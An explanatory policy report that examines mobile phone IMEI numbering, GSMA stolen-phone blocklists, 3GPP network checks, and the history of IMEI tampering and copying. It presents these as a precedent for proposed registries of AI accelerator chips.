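# Mobile phone IMEI databases and stolen-phone blocklists as a precedent for registries of AI chips

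## What an IMEI is and how a stolen phone is blocked

The International Mobile Equipment Identity, or IMEI, is a 15-digit number meant to identify one mobile device. Every phone that can join a cellular network has one, and a phone that serves two SIM cards at once has two. The manufacturer puts the number into the device, and the phone sends it to the network when it connects. Network operators can compare it with lists of stolen or unauthorised devices and refuse to connect a listed phone. Operators have pooled these lists since the 1990s through a database run by the GSMA, the mobile industry's association. Some governments, including India's, have also built their own registers.

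The phone system is a possible precedent for registries of AI accelerators, the processors built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The United States restricts their export, but the controls govern sales and do not verify where a chip ends up, as Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS*. In the recent smuggling cases they describe, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. The movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country not allowed to have it is usually called "diversion". One proposed remedy is a chip registry, a database of each controlled chip, its owner and usually its location. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a version with mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. Phone and chip registries both number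 mass-produced hardware, record the numbers and try to stop the wrong holder from using it.

IMEIs and blocklists have been in use for about thirty years, long enough to examine whether the numbers stayed reliable once people could make money by changing them, and whether the lists changed what happened to the phones.

### The phone's identity and the SIM's identity

A phone sends two identifying numbers to the network. The IMSI, stored on the SIM, identifies the subscriber so that the operator knows whose account to charge. The IMEI identifies the handset. GSMA's *IMEI Database* lists its three parts as a Type Allocation Code (the first eight digits, which identify the model), a serial number and a check digit.

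According to *International Mobile station Equipment Identities (IMEI)* (2022), a standard published by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, operators needed the IMEI to know which equipment was present on a network, regardless of who was using it. The main objective was to allow action against stolen equipment and equipment that a network could no longer accept for technical reasons.

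GSM, the second-generation digital standard, introduced this separation of device and subscription. GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025) says the SIM helped deal with subscription cloning, an older kind of fraud, because it is a secure token that the network can authenticate. The network has no equivalent way to authenticate an IMEI and accepts the number that the handset sends. Blocking therefore works only if handsets send their true numbers, and GSMA's policy statement *Mobile devices* says that the effectiveness of blocking depends on secure implementation of the IMEI in all devices.

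Swapping the SIM changes the subscriber's number but not the IMEI, which is stored in the phone. Oracle's *Equipment Identity Register Overview*, a manual for the software that operators use to check handsets, describes a person who takes out an ordinary subscription and buys a cheap handset, then steals a better one from another subscriber and moves his own SIM into it. The stolen phone works because the SIM and the subscription are genuine. The operator can't tell from the subscriber's data that the handset is stolen, and could find out only by checking its IMEI.

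### From the owner's report to the refused connection

GSMA's *Device Blocking and Data Sharing Recommended Practice* (2022) gives the fullest account of what should happen after an owner reports a phone stolen. Its recommendations are not binding, and operators differ in what they do.

The owner reports the theft to the operator by phone or through its website. The operator suspends the SIM to keep the thief from running up charges on the owner's account. The handset would still work with any other SIM, so the operator must also block its IMEI, or both IMEIs if the phone has two.

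Before blocking a phone, the operator confirms the caller's identity by its normal procedures. GSMA advises it to act in good faith without asking for a police report. The operator treats lost and stolen phones alike, since lost ones often end up in other people's hands too. It then checks that it has the right IMEI. An owner who no longer has the phone can't display its IMEI by dialling *#06#, but the packaging usually shows it. The check digit helps to catch mistakes when a customer gives the number to the help desk. The operator also searches its call records for traffic that the subscriber is known to have generated within 30 days of the report, to confirm that the IMEI belongs to this customer's phone.

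The operator must also check for duplicates. If it knows that several phones share the IMEI, GSMA advises against blocking it, because innocent customers would lose service. As a result, a stolen phone is less likely to be blocked if other handsets already use its IMEI.

The operator should add the IMEI to the blocklist in its Equipment Identity Register (EIR) within an hour of the report. The EIR is the database that determines whether a device may connect. According to GSMA, its original purpose was to let operators disable phones that lacked type approval or could interfere with the network.

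At this point the phone is blocked on only one network. To have it blocked on others, the operator uploads the entry to the GSMA Device Registry, the shared international database. Operators should upload their entries every hour. Each entry carries a reason code. GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026) has separate codes for phones that are stolen or lost, faulty, fraudulently obtained or subject to a court order, and one for IMEIs copied into several handsets. Manufacturers, insurers and companies that manage stocks of phones may also report devices. Only network operators that can block phones and have committed to doing so may download the list for that purpose.

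The Registry merges the reports but does not block phones itself. Each participating operator copies the new entries into its own system, also every hour if it follows the recommendation. If the local entry, the upload and the download each take up to an hour, a phone reported at noon should be on every participating operator's list by about three o'clock. GSMA's *IMEI Database Overview* (2014) described the same exchange, which had been running since 1996, as daily.

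When the thief or a buyer puts in a new SIM and switches the phone on, the phone tries to register with the network, which obtains its IMEI and looks it up in the EIR. GSMA recommends a check at every registration attempt and whenever the phone updates its location. If the IMEI is on the blocklist, the network refuses service, and under the ETSI standard the user should get an "illegal ME" (mobile equipment) indication. The phone cannot then make or receive ordinary calls. Emergency calls still go through because the standard forbids networks from cutting them off after an IMEI check. Wi-Fi also still works because connecting to a home router doesn't involve an EIR. For that reason, GSMA also supports locks in the phone's software.

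If the phone is found, the owner tells the operator, which removes its entry from the shared list. Only that operator can remove the entry, so an IMEI flagged by two operators stays on the list until both have removed theirs. Someone who buys a blocked phone second-hand gets little help, and the default advice is to go back to the seller.

The sequence works only where operators take part, and most of the world's operators do not. In 2025 GSMA's Jason Smith told Mobile News' *Fighting Back* that 134 operators in 44 countries were connected to the Registry, out of roughly 800 worldwide, with large gaps in parts of Asia and Africa. That is about 17%. Darren Scates of London's Metropolitan Police gave a lower figure, about 10%, in the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), though he called blocking within the UK "not too bad". Smith also said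 that some members download only part of the list, so phones stolen in certain countries still work on their networks.

### Blocklists, allowlists and grey lists

The ETSI standard provides for three kinds of list, which older documents call black, white and grey. They differ most in how they treat unlisted phones.

A blocklist names the devices to refuse, and the network admits all others, including unknown phones. A green status on the public lookup site Stolen Phone Checker therefore means only that the phone was not on GSMA's list at the time of the query. A phone stolen that morning would still come up green if its owner had not yet called the operator.

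With an allowlist, a network admits only listed devices and refuses all others, including a phone that its owner bought legitimately abroad but never registered. Importers, travellers and ordinary buyers must therefore get their phones onto the list, whereas a blocklist relies on victims to report thefts. Some countries run registers on this principle. The Device Registry contains a similar list, the Authorised TAC List, but its entries are the eight-digit model codes that GSMA has issued. An operator can use it to spot an IMEI with an invented model code, but not to detect a stolen phone of a genuine model.

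Under the ETSI standard, which now calls the grey list a "tracked list", the network admits a listed device but monitors it, unless another list bars it. National registers have also used a grey list for phones whose status the authorities have not yet decided. GSMA discontinued its own grey list in December 2020, in the same revision that dropped the colour names from its specification.

When operators combine these lists, the outcome depends on their settings. Oracle's *EIR List Determination* describes software in which one setting gives a phone the status "unknown" if it is on the blocklist but not the allowlist. Another option clears a blocklisted phone if the register holds a match for the subscriber using it. The 4G signalling rules reproduced in itecspec's *MME* require a lookup only if the operator has configured the network to make one. Whether a blocklisted phone is blocked therefore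 depends on the network, so the number of blocklist entries doesn't show how many phones are disabled.

### Who takes part and what they want

Owners of stolen phones want them back or, failing that, want the thief kept out of their data and the handset made useless. Blocking helps only to make the handset useless, and most of the benefit goes to other people, since the victim who reports the theft has already lost the phone. GSMA describes the reasoning as "a strongly held belief" that thieves will stop taking phones if blocked ones become worthless on the underground market.

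Operators have to pay for an EIR and its upkeep, and they may lose a paying customer each time they block a phone stolen from another company's customer. An operator that blocks alone also risks losing that customer to a rival. GSMA's 2025 history of device theft acknowledges that most operators chose not to use EIRs to control access, which let people easily resell and reconnect stolen phones. Operators can also use the list for their own benefit, against customers who obtain phones by fraud, but GSMA recommends that they not block devices for commercial advantage or to settle commercial disputes.

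GSMA wants more operators to join and to apply the list in full, but it can only encourage them. It says the industry did not create the problem of theft, and it asks governments to act against trafficking and to let stolen-phone data cross borders.

Manufacturers must give each device a unique IMEI and protect it against change. They and the operating system providers also control activation locks, which stop a thief from setting up a stolen phone again. Since October 2023 the Metropolitan Police have been asking Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone whose IMEI has been reported lost or stolen, which would also affect phones taken to countries where operators do not block them. By June 2025 neither company had agreed, and Scates told the committee that one of their worries was that someone might abuse the system to get another person's phone cut off. Companies also argued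 that thieves were mainly selling the phones for parts. The Independent reported in October 2025 that MPs doubted this and cited a police figure that 78% of stolen devices later connected again.

Police also use the IMEI to match a phone found on a suspect to a victim. Commander James Conway asked for phones to display the number again so that officers could read it on the spot.

Unlike GSMA, a regulator can require every operator in a country to use the same list at the same time, so no operator is at a disadvantage for blocking phones that its competitors still accept. But regulators often want a register for other reasons, such as keeping out counterfeit phones or collecting import duty, and a register can do those things well without reducing theft much.

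## What the standards require when IMEIs are allocated and checked

The GSMA sets the rules for allocating IMEIs and for sharing lists of blocked ones. 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, writes the technical specifications for phones and networks. ETSI, one of those bodies, republishes 3GPP's IMEI specification as its own standard. These documents show what manufacturers and operators agreed to do, but they can't show that anyone did it, and in several places they leave the decision to the company.

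### How a phone model gets its code

National authorities issued the first codes. A handset model had to pass an official test, called type approval, before it went on sale, and the body that approved it also issued its code. TAC originally stood for Type Approval Code. In 2000, as Europe was replacing type approval with manufacturers' own declarations of conformity, the industry asked the GSMA to take over the numbering, and it formally appointed the association in 2004. The GSMA's title in this role is Global Decimal Administrator. Its guide for manufacturers, *TAC Allocation*, describes the GSMA as the only body that 3GPP authorises to allocate the codes.

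GSMA's rulebook for allocating IMEIs, *TS.06 v28.1 IMEI Allocation and Approval Process* (September 2025), gives its overriding principles as preserving the supply of numbers, preventing duplicates and maintaining security.

GSMA's *IMEI Database Manufacturer / Brand Owner User Guide* (2015) describes the application process as it stood that year. A company applies first for itself and then for each model. The applicant should be the brand owner, the company that markets the device under its own name, even if another company builds it. It submits its name and address, its trademark registration number and the details of two contacts. A Reporting Body then reviews the application. Reporting Bodies are outside organisations that the GSMA appoints, such as the testing company TÜV SÜD and the American wireless association CTIA. They can ask for more documents about the company and its brand,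 and can reject the application.

This check of credentials was only a recommended practice until 2015, when the GSMA made it compulsory so that fewer "semi-legitimate producers of counterfeit devices" would obtain codes. Some counterfeiters had evidently been getting genuine TACs, and phones with those codes would have looked valid to any operator that checked only the TAC.

Once registered, the company buys a credit for each TAC. In 2015 a credit cost US$400, or $360 for GSMA members. The company then describes the model, including its operating system, the networks it can use and the bodies that have certified it. If the Reporting Body approves, the company receives the TAC and a certificate in its own name. GSMA now says online applications usually take no more than 48 hours, subject to payment.

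Under the 2015 guide, a company also lost access to the system on each anniversary of its registration until it had reconfirmed its details and the Reporting Body had approved them. But all of a company's staff used the same login, and GSMA allowed the company to share it with outside agencies that applied on its behalf. The login therefore identified the brand owner but not the person who had asked for a code.

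A TAC belongs permanently to one model, so the brand owner can't reuse it for another, even after the first goes out of production. The owner can correct a typing error in the brand or model name after the certificate is issued, but any real change of name requires a new application and a new code. The GSMA can withdraw a TAC, and operators then receive an instruction through the Device Registry to remove it from their lists of authorised codes.

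### What the manufacturer adds

The GSMA is responsible for only the first eight digits of an IMEI, the TAC, and the TAC holder generates the rest. 3GPP's *International Mobile Station Equipment Identity, Software Version Number and Permanent Equipment Identifier* specifies that a six-digit serial number follows the TAC and requires manufacturers to assign serial numbers in sequence. Each TAC allows a million serial numbers, so a model that sells more than a million units needs more than one TAC. If both IMEIs of a dual-SIM phone use the same TAC, that TAC covers only half a million such phones.

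Like phones, modems, tablets, payment terminals and connected cars must have an IMEI based on a GSMA code if they can join a cellular network. According to 3GPP's *General*, the chapter of the IMEI standard that contains the security rules, the IMEI is in a module inside the device, so in a car or laptop it identifies the cellular part. The allocation rules also provide test IMEIs for prototypes of models that don't yet have their own code.

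Under the same chapter, the manufacturer that installs this module is responsible for giving each device a different number and keeping detailed records of the devices it produces and delivers. When a brand hires a factory, one company may therefore hold the TAC while another has to prevent duplicates. A mistake on the production line can put one IMEI into many phones without anyone at the GSMA or the Reporting Body noticing.

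This division of work also limits what the central records contain. The GSMA knows which TACs it has issued, to whom and for which model, but it does not issue the individual IMEIs. An operator that sees an unfamiliar IMEI with a genuine TAC therefore can't tell from the GSMA's list of authorised codes whether the manufacturer ever made a phone with that serial number. To find out, it would have to consult the manufacturer's records through the brand owner. 3GPP's *Composition of IMEI* requires that an operator be able to trace equipment to its origin of production, "directly or indirectly". With modern IMEIs the route is indirect and depends on records held by a great many companies.

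### The check digit

The fifteenth digit adds no information about the phone, because anyone can calculate it from the other fourteen with the Luhn formula, which is also used to catch typing errors in payment card numbers. In the fourteen digits 49015420323751, for example, 49015420 is the TAC and 323751 is the serial number. The calculation starts by doubling every second digit from the left and, if the result has two digits, adding them together. The 9 becomes 18 and then 1 + 8 = 9; the 7 becomes 14 and then 1 + 4 = 5.

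| Digit | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The bottom row adds up to 52. The check digit is the number that brings this total to the next multiple of ten. Here it is 8, so the full IMEI is 490154203237518.

If the owner of this phone reports it stolen and reads the fifth digit as 6 instead of 5, the sum becomes 53, which gives a check digit of 7. The owner has read out an 8, so the help desk knows the number contains an error. The formula catches every error in a single digit and nearly every swap of two neighbouring digits (it misses 09 typed as 90).

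The check digit offers no protection against forgery, because a forger can calculate it too. Sequential serial numbers make forgery easier still. Someone holding the phone with serial number 323751 can add one to get 323752, work out the new digit sum (54) and check digit (6), and write down 490154203237526. That IMEI is correctly formed and quite probably belongs to another phone of the same model.

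The network doesn't use the check digit when it checks an IMEI either. A phone does not transmit the digit, and sends a zero if it fills the fifteenth place. According to the 4G signalling rules on itecspec, an EIR that receives a fifteenth digit must ignore it. The Device Registry also compares IMEIs by their first fourteen digits.

### How a network looks up a phone

3GPP's *Procedure*, another chapter of the IMEI standard, requires networks to be able to check a phone during a call and whenever it tries to gain access, except when it is disconnecting.

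In a 4G network, the mobility management entity (MME) registers phones and obtains each phone's IMEI when it first attaches. The operator "may", in 3GPP's wording, then check the IMEI with an EIR. To do so, the MME sends the EIR a request containing the IMEI. The request can also include the phone's software version number and the subscriber's IMSI, which the operator may use for its own purposes.

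If the EIR has a record of the device, it reports success and gives the device's status as allowed, tracked or prohibited. If it has no record, it reports that the equipment is unknown. The MME then acts on the response according to the operator's policy.

The sequence in 5G is much the same, but the access and mobility management function (AMF) now registers phones. The IMEI is now one type of "permanent equipment identifier", which can also be a MAC address, the hardware number used on Wi-Fi and wired networks. If the AMF needs the identifier, it sends the phone an identity request specifying the type. 3GPP's *Identification procedure* requires the phone to be ready to reply at any time while it is connected, and to include the requested identity in its reply.

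The AMF then queries the EIR much as a browser requests a web page. Under 3GPP's *Services offered by the 5G-EIR NF*, the EIR returns "200 OK" and the device's status if the device is on record. Otherwise it returns "404 Not Found", with a note that the equipment is unknown.

An operator with an allowlist will refuse an "unknown" phone, and one with only a blocklist must admit it. The specifications allow both. They leave the decision to the network and give refusing an unknown or prohibited phone as an example of what it might do next.

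Operators have a choice at the earlier steps too. 3GPP's *Overview* of the 5G register describes both the EIR and the network's identity check as optional. 3GPP's *5G-EIR*, from a newer version of the 5G architecture, still calls the EIR optional. 3GPP's *Use of the equipment identity register* leaves the use of allowed, tracked and prohibited lists to operators.

*Procedure* contains a much stricter passage, which states that the network "shall" end any access attempt or call once the EIR reports that the phone is on the prohibited list or missing from the allowed list. It treats this result like a failed authentication. Read with the other provisions, the passage applies to an operator that has installed an EIR, switched on the check and adopted a list. Even then, under the signalling specifications, the network's settings determine whether the phone is finally refused. An operator that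 never checks IMEIs against an EIR breaks no 3GPP rule, so a government that wants every network in the country to block stolen phones has to impose that requirement itself.

### Why the network can't tell whether an IMEI is true

None of these steps tests whether the IMEI belongs to the phone that sent it. The comparison with failed authentication is misleading on this point, because the network never authenticated the IMEI.

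The network does authenticate the subscriber. The SIM and the subscriber's operator each hold a copy of a secret key. When the phone connects, the network sends a random number. The SIM combines this number with the key and returns the result. The network then compares it with the result the operator calculated from its own copy. The key never crosses the network. A fraudster who knows a subscriber's IMSI still can't produce the right response, and a recording of an earlier response is useless because the random number changes each time. In 4G the phone also authenticates the network, and 3GPP's *Security Function* lists both among the system's protections.

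The IMEI check has no such exchange. The network requests an IMEI and the phone sends one. If a stolen phone sends the IMEI of a phone that nobody has reported, the EIR correctly responds that this IMEI is not on the blocklist.

A handset can report a false IMEI even when signalling is encrypted. 4G networks encrypt signalling and protect it against alteration, so an eavesdropper can't easily read or replace an IMEI on its way to the network. But the keys for this protection come from the SIM's authentication, so they show only that a message came from the handset containing a particular SIM. The handset can put a false IMEI into the message before protecting it.

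*Identification procedure*, in 3GPP's requirements for testing 3G handsets, explains that without a working procedure the network could not rely on "the identity claimed by the UE" (the user equipment, or phone). To pass the test, a phone must send its IMEI "as stored in the Mobile Equipment", so a phone with a tampered IMEI could also pass by sending the altered number it has stored.

### The rule that an IMEI must not change

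Because the system has no proof of a phone's identity, it depends on manufacturers to store the IMEI so that nobody can alter it. 3GPP requires the IMEI to be unique, to stay the same after the final production process and to resist manipulation by any means, including "physical, electrical and software" ones.

GSM networks had been running for most of the 1990s before the standards bodies tightened the wording of this rule. ETSI's *IMEI Security* (1999), a paper for one of its technical committees, argued that manufacturers and operators both had an interest in the IMEI. It helped operators block stolen phones, work around faults in particular models, trace malicious calls and investigate fraud. In December of that year, 3GPP's *Modification of section 2 to enhance IMEI security* (1999) proposed the change as a correction to the existing specification, after what its cover note called "substantial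 discussion". For GSM phones, the rule applied only to models type-approved after 1 June 2002. Later generations, beginning with 3G, had to meet it from the start of production.

The IMEISV, a longer form of the IMEI, replaces the check digit with two digits for the software version. 3GPP exempts these two digits from the permanence rule because they change when the phone's software does, so the rule covers only the TAC and the serial number.

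The standard for testing GSM phones repeats the rule but provides no test for it. 3GPP's *IMEI Security* lists the "Method of test" as "Not available". The manufacturer must instead declare that it has taken "necessary and sufficient steps" to ensure that no one can "economically" change the IMEI after production. It must also declare that the number resists tampering, but no laboratory has to try to alter the number before the phone goes on sale.

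The word "economically" means that changing an IMEI must cost more than it is worth, which depends on the price of the phone and how many phones one method works on. A technique that takes an expert a month to develop is uneconomic for one handset, but it may be very cheap to use once the expert has turned it into a program that works on every phone of that model. GSMA's *IMEI Security Technical Design Principles* acknowledges that people were changing IMEIs "with relative ease" despite the standards.

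Repairs raise a separate problem. The component that stores a phone's IMEI can fail, and the GSMA's allocation rules require a new IMEI when that component is replaced. In effect, the IMEI identifies the component and not the rest of the phone. If the phone is later stolen, the owner may report the old number from the box, and the operator will block an IMEI that the phone no longer has. The search of recent call records that the GSMA recommends before blocking should catch this mistake.

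A repairer could avoid the confusion by copying the old number into the new part, but that would break the rule. If someone later put the old part back into service, two working phones would share an IMEI. Following the rule also has a drawback, because a stolen phone with a properly numbered replacement part no longer matches its blocklist entry.

### What the Device Registry accepts and sends out

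Companies report phones to the GSMA Device Registry by uploading files. GSMA's April 2026 specification sets out the format. Each record gives an IMEI, an instruction to add it to the blocklist or remove it, and a reason code. The company may also state who asked for the change and add a short comment. The format has no field for the phone's owner or location.

One record can cover up to 500 consecutive IMEIs, which makes a stolen consignment easier to report because manufacturers number their phones in order. A file can contain up to 30,000 records, so a single upload could in principle list 15 million IMEIs. Each file ends with a count of its records so that the Registry can confirm it has received them all.

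The Registry then checks the file and returns a log of any problems. It rejects records with missing fields, badly formed IMEIs or invalid reason codes. One bad number in a range causes the whole range to fail. These checks cover only the form of the records, and the Registry leaves it to the company that reported a phone to determine whether it was stolen.

If another company has already listed the same IMEI, the Registry accepts the new entry and sends a warning. It classes the IMEI as a "known duplicate" if any company has listed it under the code for numbers copied into several phones, and otherwise as a "suspected duplicate". A suspected duplicate may turn out to be a single phone, since an operator and an insurer could both report the same theft.

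The reason codes come in pairs, one for adding an entry and one for removing it.

| Reason for listing | Who may use it | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or lost | Any approved contributor | Found |
| Faulty or broken | Any approved contributor | Repaired |
| IMEI copied into several phones | Any approved contributor | IMEI unique |
| Request from a third party, such as the police | Operators that block phones | Third party's request to remove |
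| Obtained from the operator by fraud | Operators that block phones | Validly obtained |
| Court order | Operators that block phones | Court order |

With few exceptions, an entry can be removed from the list only with the code that matches the one used to add it. An operator that lists a phone as stolen by mistake must therefore remove it as "found", and the Registry's history of that phone will then show a theft and a recovery that never happened.

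The codes also differ in how much evidence they require. To list a phone as fraudulently obtained, an operator must have evidence that supports the allegation on its face and would be enough for a police complaint, even if it never files one. The specification sets no such test for a stolen phone. The stricter rule applies when the operator itself is the alleged victim and has money at stake. Because countries define fraud differently, GSMA expects operators to use the fraud code within one country, under an agreement among themselves, and does not expect operators abroad to download the entries.

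The Registry also prepares a separate file for each operator to download. The operator sets up a "download profile" that determines which entries it receives, which allows some members to download only part of the list. The regular files contain only changes since the last one, but the operator can request the complete list.

Operators also choose between two record formats. The shorter one gives the IMEI, the action, the reason and the organisation that made the entry. The longer one adds the manufacturer and model, the time of processing and the number of current entries for that IMEI. It also marks the IMEI as unique, as listed by several companies or as a known duplicate, which can help operators follow GSMA's advice on duplicates. Older EIRs can't keep track of several reports on one phone, so their operators can use the number of entries instead and restore service when it falls to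 zero.

A national register can connect to the Registry on behalf of several operators. GSMA calls this a shared EIR and asks for an explanation of why the operators don't connect directly. The operators must all be GSMA members and must give GSMA a copy of their common agreement on how they report, block and share devices. Each operator keeps its own identity code and download profile, so the Registry still shows which operator made an entry. Each must also keep its contact details up to date, because anyone who disputes an entry has to take it up with the operator that made it.

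## How IMEIs are altered and copied

Criminals were copying phones' identities before the IMEI came into wide use. Each analogue phone had an electronic serial number (ESN), set by its manufacturer. The phone sent this number and its telephone number to the network with every call, and about every 30 seconds while it was on. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (1995) explained in a briefing for MPs that anyone with a suitable radio receiver could pick up both numbers. Programming them into another phone produced a "clone", and the network charged the clone's calls to the original subscriber.

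Two government departments found that criminals had cloned 1% of their mobile phones in 1994–95. The Office extrapolated this to about £70 million a year in fraudulent calls nationally. It thought this was consistent with operators' reports that they were losing 1% of turnover. Operators bore the cost and usually noticed the fraud before the bill went out, for example because a phone seemed to be making two calls at once.

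Changing a phone's identity, known in the trade as "re-chipping", was legal in Britain in 1995. It had begun as a way to reconnect a second-hand phone, replace a faulty one or upgrade to a new model without involving the service provider. The same equipment could give a stolen phone a new identity. Valid numbers were easy to guess because the issuing body gave manufacturers much larger blocks than they needed. This hid their production volumes from competitors but left many valid numbers unused.

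GSM's SIM card dealt with the billing fraud. The network authenticates the SIM with a secret key, so a criminal could no longer charge calls to a stranger by copying the numbers that the stranger's phone transmitted. But the network still accepted whatever IMEI the handset sent, as it had with the ESN, so changing the IMEI could make a stolen phone look like a different one. The Office warned in the same briefing, when Britain had only about 650,000 digital phones, that people could overcome the protection of both ESNs and IMEIs.

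### Four routes to a bad IMEI

In the best-known case, a thief or dealer reprograms a stolen phone's IMEI so that it no longer matches the entry on the blocklist. Other reasons for changing an IMEI include avoiding import duty in countries where phones must be registered, disguising counterfeits, hiding the origin of rerouted international calls and doing research, according to *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. An altered IMEI therefore doesn't prove that the phone was stolen.

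Other phones leave the factory with a bad IMEI. Some manufacturers never apply for a number range and instead use ranges that belong to other companies, or no valid number at all, according to a GSMA briefing note for the ITU's governing council (GSMA, 2018). GSMA associates this particularly with counterfeit phones. The ITU does not expect counterfeiters to change, because following the rules would cost them money and make their phones easier to detect.

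A factory can also give many phones the same IMEI, even if the brand owner obtained its codes properly. According to GSMA's design principles for manufacturers, software and data that aren't tied to a phone's hardware can be moved to another device, which is one reason different devices have the same IMEI. If a production line copied one phone's data into the next without changing the number, the whole batch would share it.

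Repair is the fourth route. Replacing the part that stores the IMEI gives the phone either a new number or a copy of the old one, and both can cause the mix-ups described earlier even if nobody acted dishonestly.

A central register can detect some altered IMEIs. *Challenges related to unique identifier alteration, ITU-T SG11 activities, resolution through CEIR* (Karmakar, 2023), a presentation by an engineer at India's state telecoms research centre, lists four kinds: IMEIs that are invalid, that GSMA never allocated, that GSMA allocated but the manufacturer never used, and that another phone is already using. Detecting the third kind requires the manufacturer's production records. If a phone's new IMEI has the code for its own make and model and isn't already in use, the network has no sign that the number is wrong, and the ITU considers such a phone especially hard to detect.

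Detecting a bad IMEI does not show how the phone got it. If two phones share a number, a thief, a counterfeiter, a careless factory or a repair shop could be responsible.

### Why repair was a standing weakness

The standards prohibited any change to the IMEI after manufacture, but GSMA acknowledges in its 2025 history of device theft that when GSM began, manufacturers had no technology that could enforce this "in a meaningful way". Repairs made the ban even harder to enforce. GSMA's allocation rules call for a new IMEI when the part that stores it is replaced, but servicing needs and the law in some countries, such as Turkey and China, required a repaired phone to keep its original number. Manufacturers therefore had to supply tools that authorised repairers needed to write the old number into the new part.

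Manufacturers tried to control these tools, and some allowed IMEI programming only at secure regional repair centres. According to the British Home Office's explanatory notes, *Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002* (2002), only a "very limited and strictly controlled" number of service centres had permission to change an IMEI.

Some manufacturers had also built back doors into phones so that service staff could change the IMEI easily. GSMA's design principles acknowledge that outsiders found and exploited these back doors. A back door is riskier than a tool locked up in a repair centre because it is present in every phone of the model.

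GSMA describes organised criminals targeting service centres, factories and design centres to steal tools and the private keys that manufacturers used to sign software. A phone checks the signature to confirm that software comes from its manufacturer, so a thief with the key could make altered software look genuine. The ITU's 2020 report lists this service capability first among four reasons why IMEIs were vulnerable. The others are some manufacturers' ignorance of the industry's requirements, the availability of unauthorised tools, and counterfeiters' wish to avoid detection.

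### How SIM locks paid for the skills

Much of the money for breaking into phones came from a separate business, removing SIM locks. Operators sold handsets well below cost to attract subscribers. In 1995, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, a phone with a retail price of £250 could cost £20 or less with a one- or two-year contract. To stop customers from taking subsidised phones to a competitor, operators began locking the phones to their own SIMs until the subsidy period ended.

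A grey market in removing SIM locks served people who did not wait for official unlocking, and by GSMA's account it was "extremely lucrative" from the late 1990s. Many of the first people to do this work had previously hacked car radios. SIM locks and IMEIs both depended on the phone's ability to reject unauthorised changes, and research into removing the locks often led to ways of changing IMEIs as well. Demand for unlocking probably also funded more research than phone thieves could have supported alone, since many people who had bought their phones honestly wanted to change network.

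Sophisticated international criminal groups funded some of this research. They turned the results into copy-protected products that staff in repair shops and market stalls could easily use. Altering a stolen phone therefore took little skill, and the cost of one expert's work was spread over many phones.

Other modifications added new languages, often so that stolen phones could be sold abroad. Some IMEI changes just reset the number to zeros, which according to GSMA was sometimes enough to get past an operator's EIR.

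### What the industry did about it

Between 2001 and 2006, GSMA and EICTA, a European association of technology companies, drew up nine design principles for protecting the IMEI because the 3GPP standard did not specify how to protect it.

In the 2016 edition, the first four principles require the phone to verify its software after an update, protect the IMEI from storage through to the network connection, tie software to particular hardware, and keep outsiders away from sensitive code and data. The fifth prohibits a return to older software, which could bring back a weakness the manufacturer had fixed. The rest require tamper detection and sound software development, prohibit hidden menus that give access to the IMEI, and call for measures against swapping memory components. Those measures also restrict repair, since a repairer may have a legitimate reason to replace the same component.

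The principles are guidance. A form at the back lets a manufacturer state whether all its devices meet each principle and, if not, when they will. GSMA chose not to prescribe one technical solution, and the ITU's report gives the reasons. If every manufacturer used the same protection, one successful attack would expose all their phones. A published standard would also show attackers how the protection worked, and companies might agree only on something that the least capable among them could manage. The existing standard already prohibited reprogramming but had not stopped it. These are reasonable objections to a single design, but they don't explain why nobody had to test whether a manufacturer's own design worked. The report also calls for requirements that apply worldwide.

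GSMA and the manufacturers also set up a way to report models whose IMEIs people had changed. Under GSMA's *IMEI Security Weakness Reporting and Correction Process* (2016), anyone who discovers such a model notifies GSMA in confidence. GSMA considers how strong the evidence is and whether the attack would work on a commercially significant scale. It then passes the report to the manufacturer with any available evidence, or a hacked phone if there is none.

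The manufacturer has 42 days to respond. It should propose a remedy, give a date for it and identify any other models with the same weakness. If it misses the deadline or fails to carry out its plan, GSMA informs the operators, who may take "proportionate" action. GSMA can commission a test of the corrected phone, and it reopens the case if the correction fails.

The process has large exceptions. Manufacturers need not fix a model that is out of production or will be within a reasonable period, such as three months. The stated aim is to improve security during the rest of a model's production life, which does little for phones already sold. Manufacturers also need not investigate if the only evidence is that several subscribers' phones have the same IMEI, because the phones may be another company's. The declaration that participating companies sign is not legally binding.

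GSMA has given two rather different accounts of the results. In its 2025 history, it says that security improved overall because manufacturers were willing to fix reported problems, and that the European Commission recognised the progress. In its 2018 briefing note, GSMA also reported a significant initial improvement, but said it was "universally acknowledged" that security had since dropped because neither the industry nor regulators were monitoring it. The 2018 account is more informative because GSMA was admitting a failure in its own field. Neither account gives figures, and GSMA keeps its statistics from the reporting process confidential.

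In 2017 India, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Uganda and Tunisia complained to the ITU's council that IMEIs could easily be changed after a phone was sold. The ITU's *Status report on Misuse of International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI) numbers* (2018) reproduces the correspondence that followed. GSMA agreed that some manufacturers were not meeting the security requirements, but said each manufacturer was responsible for its own compliance. India called this answer inadequate. In March 2018 GSMA announced a service to monitor both weaknesses in phones and the platforms offering to change IMEIs, and said it believed this would "resolve any lingering concerns". Two years later the ITU still reported that some manufacturers took no effective precautions.

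### The British law against reprogramming

Britain made reprogramming IMEIs a crime just as its operators were preparing to block stolen phones on all their networks. According to the Home Office notes, the reason was that operators could not bar a stolen phone if someone had changed its IMEI. The notes also cite research showing that 28% of robberies involved mobile phones, up from 8% three years earlier.

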